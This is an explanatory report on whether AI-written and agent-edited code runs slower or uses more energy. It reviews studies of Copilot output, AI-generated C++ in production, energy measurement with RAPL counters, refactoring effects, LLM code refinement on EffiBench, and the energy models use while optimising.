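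Copilot Chat's coding habits explain its inefficient code better than the trade-off Li and colleagues propose, in which the system that writes the most correct code is less efficient as a result. Their MBPP results don't support a trade-off, because Copilot passed more of those exercises than Copilot Chat (856 against 828) and produced far fewer slow programs (142 against 393). Copilot Chat's MBPP programs contained inefficient function calls in 113 cases, compared with 59 for Copilot, and on a few HumanEval exercises it wrapped simple operations in unnecessary helper functions. Across all four systems, inefficient calls and missed mathematical shortcuts make up more than 70% of the causes that the researchers identified by reading the code.

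### C++ in production

Slow code matters more in a large company's products, where it may run billions of times, than in a programming exercise. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, covers 3.52 million code changes at one large technology company from April 2025 to April 2026. The company's tools record which parts of a change a person typed and which an AI system generated. Over the year, the AI-generated share of code with known authorship rose from 29% to 69%.

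The "AI-generated" code in Tran and colleagues' study includes both the work of coding agents and inline suggestions that a programmer accepts while typing, and it comes from several generations of models. The results therefore describe agents only in part, and Tran and colleagues can't say whether older models caused most of the problems.

For the C++ code, they counted warnings from static analysis, which searches code for known problem patterns without running it. They analyzed the final code, after review. Warnings about needless copying and memory allocation were 1.39 times as frequent in AI-generated code as in human-written code. Just over half of these warnings concerned a missing "move". When a C++ program passes on a large object it no longer needs, it can either move the object, which hands over the existing memory, or copy it, which allocates new memory and duplicates the contents.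 Both give the same result, so a functional test passes either way.

The AI-generated code had more efficiency warnings than the human code, almost entirely because of copying and allocation. It had fewer warnings about redundant work (0.79 times the human rate), inefficient data structures (0.80) and low-level overhead (0.56). Its rate of correctness and safety warnings was also slightly lower, at 0.94 times the human rate.

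AI-generated code also contained about twice as many loops and made less use of expert-optimized library functions. The size of the second difference is unclear because Tran and colleagues report library use as about 0.4 times the human rate in a table but 30–40% lower in the text. They suggest that general-purpose models lack enough knowledge of the company's internal code to use it. That could explain why models rewrite functions that an internal library already provides, but it explains less well why they underuse C++'s standard library, which is public and common in their training data.

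The inefficiencies seem more like habit than neglect, because the same few recur, in the same direction, across a year of changes. They don't seem to be a trade-off either, since there is no sign that the extra copying helped the code pass its tests.

Static warnings are only indirect evidence of slowness. Two experts working with Li and colleagues inspected 50 static warnings in generated code and confirmed a real performance problem in 46%. Copilot Chat had the lowest rate of static warnings on all three sets of Python programs but by far the highest rate of measured slowdowns on MBPP. Li and colleagues' warnings came from different tools and languages than those for the C++ code, so the 46% can't be applied directly to that code, but it is a good reason to look at the resources the production code used.

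### What the "5–8%" increase measures

Tran and colleagues report a 5–8% increase in compute resource consumption for mostly AI-generated code. They tracked two groups of about 6,000 C++ functions each, one mostly AI-generated and the other mostly human-written, matched by how heavily developers edited them. By early 2026, processor use had grown to about 1.31 times its starting level in the AI-heavy group and 1.25 times in the human group. Memory use had grown to nearly 1.36 times and 1.25 times, respectively. Relative to starting levels, processor use was therefore about 5% higher in the AI-heavy group than in the human group, and memory use was 8% to 9% higher.

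The figure therefore compares growth in processor time, not the total amount used. It doesn't mean that an AI-generated function uses 5% more processor time than a human-written function that does the same job. The AI-heavy functions might have started out using more or less processor time than the others, and a growth rate would not show that difference.

Resource use here is also expressed as a share of the whole application's use. A function that took 1% of its application's processor time at the start and grew by the AI group's average would take 1.31% at the end. The shares add up to 100%, so if some functions' shares grow, others must shrink. The application's total resource use could still rise, fall or stay the same.

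The study can't show that AI caused the faster growth, as the researchers acknowledge, because nobody assigned functions to AI or to people at random. AI-generated changes were longer than human-written ones (a median of 89 lines against 33) and contained a larger share of new code (83% against 60%). Functions that developers edited with AI may therefore have gained more features, which take more processor time whoever writes them. Developers may also have used AI more in products whose traffic was growing. Matching functions by the amount of editing removes some of these differences, but two functions with the same number of edited lines can still differ greatly in how much computation the edits added.

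A second comparison looks at how processor time was spent. Between the first and last months, the share of processor cycles spent in constructors, the code that sets up new objects, rose by 1.31 percentage points in the AI-heavy functions and barely changed in the human-written ones. More copying would have that effect, so this result supports a link between the warnings and the growth. The two groups diverged most, by about 3.5 points, in the share of cycles spent on direct processing, outside library calls. This gap is harder to interpret because most of it came from a 2.57-point fall in the human-written functions, while the AI-heavy ones rose by only 0.88 points. The human-written code may have improved, for example through a project to optimize old functions, without AI making the other group much worse.

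Developers had little reason to notice any of this. AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, but after merging them, developers reverted them only about 0.9 times as often. Tran and colleagues take this as evidence that review and automated checks catch the serious errors. Developers usually revert a change because it broke something, and a function that takes 5% longer still works, so the low revert rate is good evidence that the code worked but almost no evidence about its speed or memory use. The researchers also found no clear link between review time and whether inefficient code survived review.

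### Does feedback remove the inefficiency?

If habit causes these inefficiencies, pointing them out should help. Tran and colleagues tested this on 50 C++ functions, each with at least one of the targeted efficiency warnings. They deleted the body of each function and asked a coding agent to write it again under three conditions: with basic instructions, with general feedback added, and with feedback that named the specific kinds of inefficiency to avoid. They repeated each condition three times.

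The original functions averaged 1.28 warnings. The agent's versions averaged 1.26 with basic instructions, 1.22 with general feedback and 1.12 with specific feedback. The researchers also ran each new version and scored it 1 if it was more efficient than the original, 0.5 if about equal and 0 if less efficient. Instruction count counted twice as much as memory in the score.

| Condition | Warnings per function | Efficiency score (0.5 = parity) |
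|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.28 | – |
| Basic instructions | 1.26 | 0.294 |
| General feedback | 1.22 | 0.342 |
| Specific feedback | 1.12 | 0.385 |

Tran and colleagues describe the rise from 0.294 to 0.385 as a 31% improvement, but the best score is still below parity. At 0.385, the share of new versions that were less efficient than the original was 23 percentage points higher than the share that were more efficient. With basic instructions, the gap was 41 points. The researchers had also picked the originals for their inefficiencies, which made them an undemanding standard. The score doesn't measure how much efficiency changed, so the typical loss could be large or trivial.

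The researchers argue that the inefficiencies come mostly from default settings and missing context, and that the models could do better. They also write that the preference for loops vanishes with proper guidance, but they report results only for warnings and efficiency scores. The trial supports only the weaker conclusion that specific feedback removed part of the problem. Its advantage over general feedback was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

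Li and colleagues got a similarly mixed result with their older systems. They added pairs of slow and fast programs to the prompt to illustrate the causes of slowness they had found. Across the four systems, the number of slow MBPP programs fell from 687 to 439, out of 2,753 that passed their tests under every prompt. On the computation-heavy EvalPerf tasks, the number barely changed with the same examples, from 260 to 252 out of 352. Asking the systems to reason step by step about performance increased the number of slow MBPP programs to 774. For Copilot, it also raised the number that used too much memory from 57 to 214.

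Examples can correct a familiar mistake, such as calling a slow function when a faster one exists. They help less when speed depends on finding a better algorithm for the particular problem. In both experiments, someone had measured the code and worked out what was wrong before writing the feedback.

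## Why can a reasonable edit raise energy use?

A program uses more energy if it runs for longer or makes the processor draw more power. A slow patch usually uses more energy because it runs longer. But an edit can also increase power draw while the running time stays the same or even falls, and an overseer who only times the patch won't notice the increase.

### A faster program that uses more energy

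Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so:

energy (joules) = average power (watts) × time (seconds)

Suppose a program runs on one processor core for 10 seconds while the processor draws 20 watts, so the run uses 200 joules. A coding agent, asked to make the program faster, splits the work among several cores. The program now finishes in 4 seconds, but the processor draws 65 watts, so the run uses 260 joules, 30% more than before.

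A speedup saves energy only if power rises by a smaller factor than speed. In this example, the program runs 2.5 times as fast, so power must stay below 2.5 × 20 = 50 watts. At 45 watts, the 4-second version would use 180 joules and save 10%. *Energy Consumption of TLS, Searchable Encryption and Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes the break-even case, in which spreading a program over 4, 16 or 32 cores divides its running time by that number but leaves its energy use about the same. Real programs can use more energy on multiple cores, because coordinating the cores also takes energy.

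A reward for speed favors the 4-second version, as would a developer who only timed the program. Power draw can mislead too, as *Garbage Collection and Energy Consumption in Java* (2026) points out, because a program that draws less power may run longer. At 15 watts for 20 seconds, the program would use 300 joules, more than either version above.

### Reading the processor's energy counters

Intel processors have built-in energy counters called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit). The counters add up energy in microjoules and refresh about once a millisecond (Diamond and Stoico, *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?*, 2026). One counter covers the whole processor package, and others cover the cores, the built-in graphics and the memory. The standard Linux tool perf can read a counter before and after a command and report the difference. If the package counter reads 5,000 joules when a program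 starts and 5,260 when it ends, the processor used 260 joules during the run.

The earliest RAPL counters estimated energy from a model of the processor. *Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* (2025) explains that Intel's Haswell generation replaced these estimates with power measurements, and that the available counters still vary between manufacturers and processor models.

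A function that finishes in a few microseconds is too short to measure with a counter that refreshes every millisecond, so researchers run it many times in a row. Reading the counters very often slows the program, because each reading takes processor time. Diamond and Stoico took a thousand readings a second with five existing tools and found that the tools slowed the measured programs by between 0.25% and 46.75%. Taking only two readings, one before the run and one after, avoids nearly all of this slowdown.

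The RAPL energy counters don't measure much of the computer. *Developer Attitudes and Practices Towards Optimizing Software Energy Consumption* (Weber, Mailach and colleagues, 2026) lists separate graphics cards, storage and network hardware among the parts they leave out. They also leave out the screen, the fans and the losses in the power supply. The package counter can't separate one program's energy use from another's, so a background update that starts during the measurement adds to the total.

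These omissions can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the rest of the computer draws a steady 30 watts and the computer sleeps as soon as the program finishes. The original version then uses 10 × (20 + 30) = 500 joules and the parallel version uses 4 × (65 + 30) = 380 joules, so the parallel version saves energy. If the computer stays on, the other parts use the same energy in both cases, and the parallel version uses at least 60 joules more than the original.

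### When running time is a good guide

For many edits, running time is still a good guide to energy use. In *It's Not Easy Being Green*, Van Kempen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) reexamined a well-known ranking of programming languages by energy use, in which Lua programs took 83 times as long as C programs but used only 46 times the energy. They attribute the difference to the number of cores in use. Nearly all the Lua programs ran on one core, while many programs in other languages used several, so the Lua programs ran for a long time at low power. Once the researchers accounted for the number of busy cores, energy was proportional to running time. Memory used only 2% to 8% as much energy as the processor.

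An edit that keeps the same number of cores busy should therefore change energy use roughly in proportion to running time. The Astropy repairs are probably such edits. The slowest took 2.3 times as long as the fastest on the same test, so it probably used a little over twice the energy.

Weber and colleagues collect cases from earlier research in which the link between run time and energy use is strong, weak, reversed or absent. When a program encodes video, energy rises almost in proportion to time on a single core and less steeply on several. Matching DNA sequences involves constant memory access, and spreading that work over more cores can shorten the run while raising its energy use. Different configurations of the same database can take the same time but differ by up to 25% in energy, because the settings change how the database uses storage and memory. An agent that edits a configuration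 file could cause a difference of that size without affecting any timing test.

Even developers who care about energy use often rely on indirect measures of it. Weber and colleagues surveyed 134 developers, of whom 45 said that energy use influences their decisions. Of those 45, 28 said they assess it by processor utilization, 22 by running time, 20 by measuring power at the plug, and 12 by reading RAPL. Only four assessed energy after every commit.

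### Energy use across project histories

A tool called EnergyTrackr measures energy use commit by commit. It builds successive versions of a Java project, runs each version's tests repeatedly in random order, reads the processor's energy use with perf and compares each commit with the one before. Two papers from overlapping teams report results.

In April 2026, Bechet, Maquoi and colleagues introduced EnergyTrackr in *Systematic Detection of Energy Regression and Corresponding Code Patterns in Java Projects* and looked for the code changes behind the differences in energy use. In October, Maquoi, Bechet and colleagues applied it to five projects, one of which was also in the April paper, in *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories*. They added running times and a faster search that skips stretches of history where energy use seems stable, but they did not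 analyze code patterns, so all the findings from EnergyTrackr about causes come from the April paper.

| | April | October |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 3 | 5 |
| Commits | 3,232 | 1,932 |
| Significant increases | 374 (11.6%) | 214 (11.1%) |
| Significant decreases | 336 (10.4%) | 127 (6.6%) |
| Significant increases of at least 5% | 28 (0.9%) | 23 (1.2%) |

About one commit in nine detectably raised energy use, though some of these results would occur by chance. Only about one in a hundred raised it by 5% or more. The counts also include commits that changed the tests, and adding tests makes the test run use more energy without making the software less efficient. In fastexcel, a library for spreadsheet files, energy use fell from 1,339 to 589 joules at a commit that changed how the tests were run.

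To look for causes, Bechet and colleagues set aside commits that changed the tests, read 20 of the remaining significant ones, and found recurring patterns in 13. Six of the 13 upgraded a dependency, meaning outside code the project relies on. Three involved early exits, which are checks that stop the work as soon as the answer is known. The rest involved unnecessary work, such as looking up the same entry twice or creating a large pool of objects before the program needs them.

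One example comes from Jsoup, a library that reads web pages. Jsoup keeps each tag's name both as written and in a normalized form, and it can receive the name in pieces. The code below shows how a developer changed the way Jsoup handles each new piece (*append* in the code).

```java
// Before: normalize the whole name again
tagName = tagName == null ? append : tagName.concat(append);
normalName = ParseSettings.normalName(tagName);

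// After: normalize only the new piece
tagName = tagName == null ? append : tagName.concat(append);
String normalAppend = ParseSettings.normalName(append);
normalName = normalName == null ? normalAppend : normalName.concat(normalAppend);
```

If a name arrives in ten equal pieces, the old code normalizes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 pieces' worth of text, and the new code normalizes 10. The change cut the energy used by Jsoup's test run by 3%. The old version is shorter and easier to read, so a later edit could plausibly restore it to simplify the code. Tests that check only the resulting names would still pass.

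Bechet and colleagues present their patterns as likely causes of energy regressions, but this example is an improvement, as are their examples for every other pattern except dependency upgrades. Adding an early exit saved 4.3%, and creating objects only when needed saved 16%. These commits are good evidence that the earlier versions wasted energy, but they don't show how often developers introduce such waste.

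The one example of an increase is an upgrade of junit-jupiter, which raised the energy used to run the same tests by 6.1%. Because junit-jupiter is part of a testing framework, the increase affects people who run Jsoup's tests, not people who use Jsoup.

The October measurements also suggest that most of these energy regressions were ordinary slowdowns. Dividing average energy by average running time gives between 240 and 251 watts for every project. Across each project's history, energy varied about as much as changes in running time would predict at that power. Timing the tests would therefore have caught most of the larger regressions. This may not be true on other machines, because Maquoi and colleagues used a large server with a fixed clock speed and its power-saving features turned off. Such a server draws a lot of power even when few cores are busy, which could hide differences that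 would matter on a laptop.

EnergyTrackr is hard to add to the automated checks that many projects run on each pull request, because those checks often run on machines that don't grant the permissions perf needs.

### Refactoring in a controlled test

Refactoring means restructuring code without intending to change what it does, so a good refactoring should pass the same tests as the original code, but it can still change how much work the processor does. Wang, Li and Tan (2026), in *Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring*, built small before-and-after Java programs for 68 types of refactoring, using examples from Martin Fowler's standard book on the subject.

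For each pair of programs, a language model wrote workloads in five sizes, from 100 to 1,000,000 items, and a sixth workload combined all five. The researchers measured each version 30 times on each workload, on an Apple M4 Pro computer. Their tool, JoularJX, gets its readings on a Mac from Apple's powermetrics software instead of RAPL. They got complete results for 64 pairs, which gave 384 comparisons.

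Energy use changed significantly in 199 of the comparisons (51.8%), with 113 increases and 86 decreases. It changed by at least 10% in 107 (27.9%). Chance would produce about 19 significant results, so most of these differences are real. Of the 42 changes of at least 50%, 34 were increases, partly because an edit that doubles energy use counts as +100% but reversing that edit counts as −50%.

Twelve types raised energy use on all six workloads, six lowered it on all six, and four raised it on some and lowered it on the rest. The table shows some of the types that had a consistent effect.

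| Refactoring | What changes | Median change in energy |
|---|---|---|
| Replace error code with exception | A method reports failure by throwing an exception instead of returning a special value | +13,022% |
| Replace type code with subclasses | Each kind of object gets its own class instead of a label | +294% |
| Split loop | Two loops each do one job instead of one loop doing both | +51% |
| Replace loop with pipeline | A chain of operations replaces a loop | +13% |
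| Extract class | Part of a class moves into a new class | +9% |
| Inline class | One class absorbs another | −5% |
| Remove subclass | A class absorbs its specialized version | −39% |
| Replace inline code with function call | A call to an existing function replaces repeated code | −56% |

The percentages are less general than they look, because every type of edit but one had only one example. Extracting a function, which means moving a block of code into its own function, had four examples, with significant effects ranging from a 70% decrease to a 30% increase. The 13,022% figure comes from a small program that runs little besides the changed code. In a real application that rarely throws an exception, the same edit might make no measurable difference.

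Replacing a loop with a pipeline is a typical cleanup. In Wang and colleagues' example, a method returns the names of the programmers in a list of people. The original version uses a loop. The new version uses a pipeline of Java stream operations to filter the people, take their names and collect the results. On the combined workload, energy use rose 13%, from 102.5 to 115.8 joules. The stream version also took 16% longer and created more temporary objects, which Java later had to clear away.

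Input size can change the direction of the effect. In 29 of the 64 pairs, the result (increase, decrease or no significant change) varied with input size, and ten of those pairs showed a significant increase at one size and a significant decrease at another. A developer who measures a refactoring on one small test could therefore misjudge its effect on energy use in practice.

An edit's effect on energy use also depends on what the compiler does with the code. Java normally compiles frequently used code into faster machine instructions while the program runs. When Wang and colleagues switched this off for 30 of the pairs, only half gave the same result as before, and five of the 14 significant effects reversed direction. Reading the source code is therefore a poor way to predict energy use.

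Running time was the best explanation the researchers found. In the significant comparisons, it changed in the same direction as energy use 94% of the time, while average power did so 59% of the time. Memory allocation and the clearing of unused objects explained some cases but showed no consistent pattern.

In *Evaluating the impact of code smell refactoring on the energy consumption*, Anwar, Pfahl and Srirama (2019) used an external power meter to measure the energy use of three Android apps on a phone before and after refactoring. Removing duplicated code or type checks cut energy use by up to 10.8%, and the savings did not seem directly related to running time. Removing type checks is similar to replacing type codes with subclasses, which almost quadrupled energy use in Wang and colleagues' example. These opposite results are another reason not to treat a type of refactoring as good or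 bad for energy in general.

### Refactoring in real projects

Wang and colleagues also measured 481 real refactoring commits from 430 Java projects, using each project's own tests as the workload. They checked by hand that each commit only restructured code. Energy use changed significantly in 36 commits (7.5%). It rose in 15 of them, by a median of 16.6%, and fell in the other 21, by a median of 17.5%.

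Significant changes may be rarer here because the refactored code is a small part of what the tests run. Probably fewer than 36 commits had a real effect, since chance alone would produce about 24 significant results, split evenly between increases and decreases. The measurements were also noisy. Across all 481 commits, average energy use rose by more than 9.7% in a quarter and fell by more than 6.4% in another quarter, though most of these changes were not statistically significant.

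Noise could also explain why the commits differed from the controlled programs. Of the 36 commits, 32 had complete data. Running time changed significantly in the same direction as energy in only six of those, while energy per second moved with total energy in 31. This could mean that real refactorings affect power much more than time, and some may, for example by changing how many cores the tests keep busy. But errors in the power readings would produce the same pattern, and they are at least as likely an explanation because there were so few significant results beyond those expected by chance.

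Repeated energy measurements take time, so the researchers tested whether existing methods could identify the 15 energy increases without measurement. They gave each method information about the code, the size of the change, the test coverage, the types of refactoring and the change itself. Two of the three conventional machine-learning methods found none of the increases. The third, logistic regression, found a fifth of them, but only 3.1% of its warnings were correct, which is no better than picking commits at random, since 3.1% of the commits had increases.

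GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, found 36% of the increases, but only about one in 18 of its warnings was correct. This is better than random guessing but too inaccurate to be useful. A larger, more recent model might do better, but if most of the 15 increases happened by chance, no method could reliably predict them from the code. So the test is stronger evidence that energy regressions are hard to label than that models can't recognize them.

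### From people's edits to agents' edits

People made nearly all the edits whose origin is clear. Fowler's examples come from books published in 1999 and 2018. In the April EnergyTrackr study, the history of univocity-parsers ends in April 2021, before coding agents were in use, and most of Jsoup's history since 2011 also predates them. The October study includes commits up to June 2026, and agents may have written some of them, but Maquoi and colleagues don't report who did. Wang and colleagues took their 481 commits from earlier research collections and don't report authorship either.

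A program's energy use depends on its code, workload and machine, not on who wrote it. If an agent replaces the loop in Wang and colleagues' example with the same pipeline, the program will use about 13% more energy on the same computer. Agents can therefore raise energy use through edits that reviewers would consider reasonable. The studies don't show how often this happens, which depends on the edits agents choose and the code they change.

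The near balance of increases and decreases doesn't settle this either, because Fowler's catalog includes many refactorings that undo one another. In Wang and colleagues' examples, extracting a class raised energy use and inlining one lowered it, so a test that covers both will show increases and decreases. Agents may not choose so evenly. AI-generated C++ repeats a few inefficiencies, such as needless copying, and agents could have similar habits when they refactor. An agent that often extracts classes and seldom inlines them would cause more of the increases and fewer of the decreases.

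## Do coding agents raise energy use when they write, clean up or speed up code?

AI-written programs often use more energy than good human solutions to the same exercise, but most of the evidence comes from short exercises and small or outdated models. Asking a model to speed up its own code lowers energy use about as often as it raises it. The model also uses energy while it works, and only code that runs thousands or millions of times can save enough energy to make up for that.

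### Refining code for speed

*Green Code or Costly Code?* (Emami, Weigell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether code that models refine for speed also uses less energy than human code. The test used EffiBench, a set of 1,000 exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practice for job interviews. Each exercise comes with a Python solution that the site's users rated highly, so the study compared the models' code with strong human code.

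The 11 models have between 3 and 35 billion parameters and come from four open families: Qwen, GLM, Ministral and Nemotron. Each model wrote a first draft and revised it over five rounds using the EffiLearner method. In each round, a profiler recorded how much time and memory each line of the program used. The model received this profile and wrote a new version, which replaced the old one if it passed the tests.

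The researchers ran every model through the process four times, once with default settings, once with more random output, once with a lower limit on input text, and once with half the maximum output length, for a total of 44 configurations. They ran each final program 60 times and measured its processor energy with a tool that separates one program's energy use from another's by combining RAPL with counts of each process's activity.

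In 42 of the 44 configurations, the models' programs used 4% to 886% more energy per problem than the human solutions. The excess averaged 0.26 joules per run for the Qwen models and 0.66 joules for the Ministral models, and it reached 1.94 joules for GLM-4.6V-Flash. The two exceptions were Qwen3.5-9B with more randomness, which used 0.65 joules less per run than the human solutions, and Nemotron-Cascade with shorter output, which used 0.02 joules less but solved only 4.8% of the problems.

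The excess was largest for the models that solved the fewest problems. With default settings, the GLM models solved about a quarter of them, and the Qwen models solved between 51% and 81%. Weaker models may write more wasteful code. But Emami and colleagues don't state whether they excluded programs that gave wrong answers, so those programs may also have inflated the averages.

### Did the speed objective cause the excess?

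When a model's refined code uses more energy than human code, the cause could be optimizing for speed or a first draft that was already wasteful. Emami and colleagues also measured the first drafts, and most of the evidence suggests that the drafts were the cause. Refinement lowered energy use in 20 configurations and raised it in 24, a split that could easily occur by chance if refinement had no consistent effect. The largest increase was 0.54 joules per run, so at least 1.4 of the 1.94 extra joules that GLM-4.6V-Flash's code used compared with human code must have been present in its first draft.

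EffiLearner keeps any revision that passes the tests, without checking whether it uses less energy or runs faster. A model can therefore replace an efficient program with a wasteful one and build on the wasteful one in the next round. Emami and colleagues attribute a significant share of the increases in energy use to this missing check, so the increases aren't evidence of a trade-off between energy and speed.

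Refinement reduced energy use in a similar experiment. In *Do LLMs Dream of Energy-Efficient Code?*, Di Bernardo, Capozzi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o its own correct programs, with a profile of where each spent its running time, and asked for optimized versions. The original programs used on average 1.68 times as much energy as the human solutions, and the optimized versions used 1.32 times as much. The share of exercises GPT-4o solved fell from 78.5% to 71.9%, so some of the improvement could have come from difficult exercises dropping out of the average. But the number of exercises on which GPT-4o clearly used less energy than the human solution rose from 262 to 281.

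### Equal time, more energy

Emami and colleagues conclude that speed and energy efficiency are different goals, and their figures seem to support this strongly. With default settings, the refined code from all 11 models used more energy than the human solutions, even though code from seven of the models ran slightly faster on average and code from the other four was at most 5% slower.

The size of the gap is hard to explain, though. GLM-4.6V-Flash's programs took 0.131 seconds per run, 4% longer than the human-written ones, and used 1.94 joules more. That is about 15 extra watts while running, more than one busy core on a server like the study's would normally draw in total. A short Python program usually keeps only one core busy, so its power draw shouldn't vary that much.

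The way the researchers measured time may explain part of the gap. They timed the programs under a profiler but measured energy in separate runs in which Python had already started. Suppose starting Python and other fixed work took 0.11 of a program's 0.12 seconds. A version that did twice as much computation would take only 8% longer, but its measured energy use would double because that measurement leaves out the fixed work.

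Di Bernardo and colleagues used the same benchmark and found no such gap. GPT-4o's first programs averaged 1.75 times the human running time and 1.68 times the human energy, and for all eight models tested, the energy ratio was slightly below the time ratio. The 886% figure is therefore weak evidence that fast code can draw a lot of power. There is stronger evidence that the models' code usually used somewhat more energy than the human code, because that finding doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

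### AI-written and human-written programs

Di Bernardo and colleagues compared the models' first drafts with human solutions on 812 of the EffiBench exercises. They discarded programs that failed any test, ran each remaining program repeatedly for at least two seconds, and ran the human solution the same number of times. They counted a win for the model if its program used at least 10% less energy than the human one, and a loss if it used at least 10% more. The table shows four of the eight models.

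| Model | Solved | Won | Drew | Lost | Average energy, human = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 262 | 120 | 255 | 1.68 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.8% | 185 | 95 | 165 | 1.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46.8% | 133 | 82 | 165 | 2.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9% | 14 | 14 | 52 | 9.45 |

Programs by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat the human-written ones on energy use in more exercises than they lost, but used about 50% to 70% more energy on average. The average can be higher because a program can save at most 100% of the energy the human-written one uses, but can also use ten times as much. For example, if GPT-4o's winning programs used 60% as much energy as the human-written ones, its losing programs would have to use about three times as much as the human-written ones to bring the average to 1.68 times.

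The average also overstates the excess because a doubling counts for more than a halving, as with the percentage changes for refactoring. If one program uses half as much energy as the human-written version and another uses twice as much, their average ratio is 1.25.

Di Bernardo and colleagues read the programs that wasted the most energy and found that the main causes were unsuitable data structures and loops that ran longer than necessary. In one exercise, the program must split a whole number into parts with the largest possible product. For 10, the answer is 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. Gemini's program worked out the answer for every smaller number by trying every split of each, which takes 1,222 steps for the number 50. GPT-3.5's program repeatedly split off threes, which give the largest product, and takes 16 steps for the same number.

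Emami and colleagues cite two other comparisons that also favor human code. Islam and colleagues tested models on 878 EffiBench problems and found that the best model's code used 1.17 times as much energy as human code, with ratios as high as 449 on some types of problem. Tuttle and colleagues found that AI-written programs beat human ones in only 5.7% of 192 cases, far below GPT-4o's 41%.

### Why the studies disagree

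Some researchers have found AI-written code that matches or beats human code. In *AI-Powered, But Power-Hungry?*, Solovyeva, Weidmann and Castor (2025) had GitHub Copilot, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-mini solve hard LeetCode problems in Python, Java and C++. The models' code sometimes outperformed an efficient human solution, depending on the language. Peng and colleagues collected repairs from current agents and found that they needed about as many processor instructions as the developers' own, which suggests similar energy use.

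Programming language explains some of the disagreement. Solovyeva and colleagues got their best results in Python, where, they note, efficiency tends to matter least in practice. Emami and colleagues suggest that the gap between models and people may narrow in compiled languages such as C++. But Solovyeva's results, and the needless copying that Tran and colleagues found in AI-generated C++, give some reason to expect it to widen.

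The task probably matters more. A LeetCode exercise leaves the whole algorithm to the model, and a poor choice can multiply the computation required. A bug fix usually changes a few lines of a program that already has its main algorithms, so the model has fewer ways to make it much less efficient. The human baselines also differ, because EffiBench uses popular solutions from a site where people compete on efficiency, while a bug fix is compared with whatever fix the developer happened to write.

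Newer models seem to write faster code. On EffiBench, Di Bernardo and colleagues found that code from older models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, took 4 to 11 times as long to run as the human solutions. In Emami and colleagues' tests, first drafts from recent models with 3 to 14 billion parameters ranged from 3% faster to 9% slower. Fixed start-up time may have hidden some of the remaining difference, but the newer models solve far more problems, so at least part of the improvement is real. Neither team tested the leading commercial models of 2026.

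No single ratio describes the energy use of AI-written code, because studies differ so much. Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* and found that results depend heavily on the model, task, benchmark and experimental setup. They also found that few researchers had checked their energy readings with an external power meter.

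### Cleaning up code

Static analyzers can flag "energy smells", coding patterns believed to waste energy, and a coding agent can then rewrite the flagged code. *Identifying and Repairing Energy Smells with Agent Skills* (Mehditabar, Rajput and Sharma, 2026) cites an experiment by Di Fiore, Di Rocco and Muccini (2026) in which a team of AI agents repaired smells that plugins for SonarQube, a widely used analyzer, had reported in Java classes. According to Mehditabar and colleagues, this kind of repair can make code less energy-efficient, but they don't give figures for how often this happens or how large the losses are.

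An analyzer works only from the text of the code, which is a poor guide to energy use. Mehditabar and colleagues found the patterns unreliable in their own tests. Two of them wrote 230 small Python repairs, each removing a known cause of waste, and measured the code's energy use before and after. Only 146 (63%) saved energy on at least one input without using more on any other. The remaining 84 either made no measurable difference or increased energy use on some input.

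Agents did about as well on real projects. In three open-source Python codebases, agents running Claude models used a tool that measured energy as they attempted repairs, and 68.6% of the 258 measured repairs saved energy. These agents had an advantage over agents that tidy code to make it readable, because they were trying to save energy and could see whether they had succeeded.

Code that is already in good shape may have less to gain. Anwar and colleagues refactored three Android apps, and removing a single type of code smell slightly raised energy use in one of them. That app was the smallest and seemed to have the best code to begin with. If this holds more widely, an agent told to clean up a whole codebase is most likely to increase energy use in the parts that least needed cleaning.

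### The energy the agent uses

The agent's own electricity use is a second hidden cost, on top of any change in the energy the program uses. When an agent optimizes a program, the savings repay this cost only after enough runs:

runs needed = energy spent optimizing / energy saved per run

Suppose an agent uses one megajoule (a million joules, or 0.28 kilowatt-hours) on an optimization that saves 0.5 joules per run. The program must run two million times to save as much energy as the agent used. A script that runs once a minute would take almost four years to do that, and a web service that calls the code 100 times a second would take less than six hours.

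Emami and colleagues report that each of the 44 configurations used between 0.79 and 8.68 megajoules on the 1,000 exercises, including the first drafts. For 42 of them, the final code uses more energy than the human solutions, so running it never recovers the energy used to generate it. For Qwen3.5-9B, they divide the 2.21 megajoules used by a saving of 0.65 joules and get a break-even point of 3.4 million runs per problem.

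That figure is too high for a single program, because the 2.21 megajoules covered work on all 1,000 exercises. That averages about 2,210 joules per exercise, which a program would save over 3,400 runs. Dividing the total among only the 64.5% of exercises the model solved raises this to about 5,300 runs. A function in a busy program could run that many times within a minute, but a script for a one-off analysis never would.

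Whether the human solution is the right comparison depends on whether good human code already exists. If it does, using it requires no additional energy for writing code. If someone would have to write it, that takes energy too, which Emami and colleagues count as zero. The model's 2,210 joules would run a 30-watt laptop for 74 seconds, so a person who spends half an hour on the exercise would use far more electricity.

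An overseer who already has a slow program should compare the optimized version with that program. Coignion and colleagues did this in an earlier experiment, which Emami and colleagues summarize. They found that the optimized program had to run between under 100 and 220,324 times before it saved as much energy as the optimization had used. At the low end, a very inefficient program went from 318 joules per run to 2.6. At the high end, the model cut the program's energy use by 49%.

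When an agent's code is less efficient than the alternative, there are two hidden energy uses, the energy used to write the code and the extra energy used each time it runs. The number of runs determines which is larger. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B used about 3,100 joules per exercise. If its code wastes 0.26 joules per run, the average for its model family, the total waste exceeds the energy used to write the code after about 12,000 runs.

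### Cheaper models and larger teams

Energy use per exercise can be misleading if the model often fails, so the table divides Emami and colleagues' totals by the number of exercises each model solved.

| Configuration | Solved | Kilojoules per exercise | Kilojoules per solved exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 51.3% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 78.6% | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.0% | 8.6 | 10.6 |
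| Nemotron-Cascade | 43.2% | 3.1 | 7.1 |
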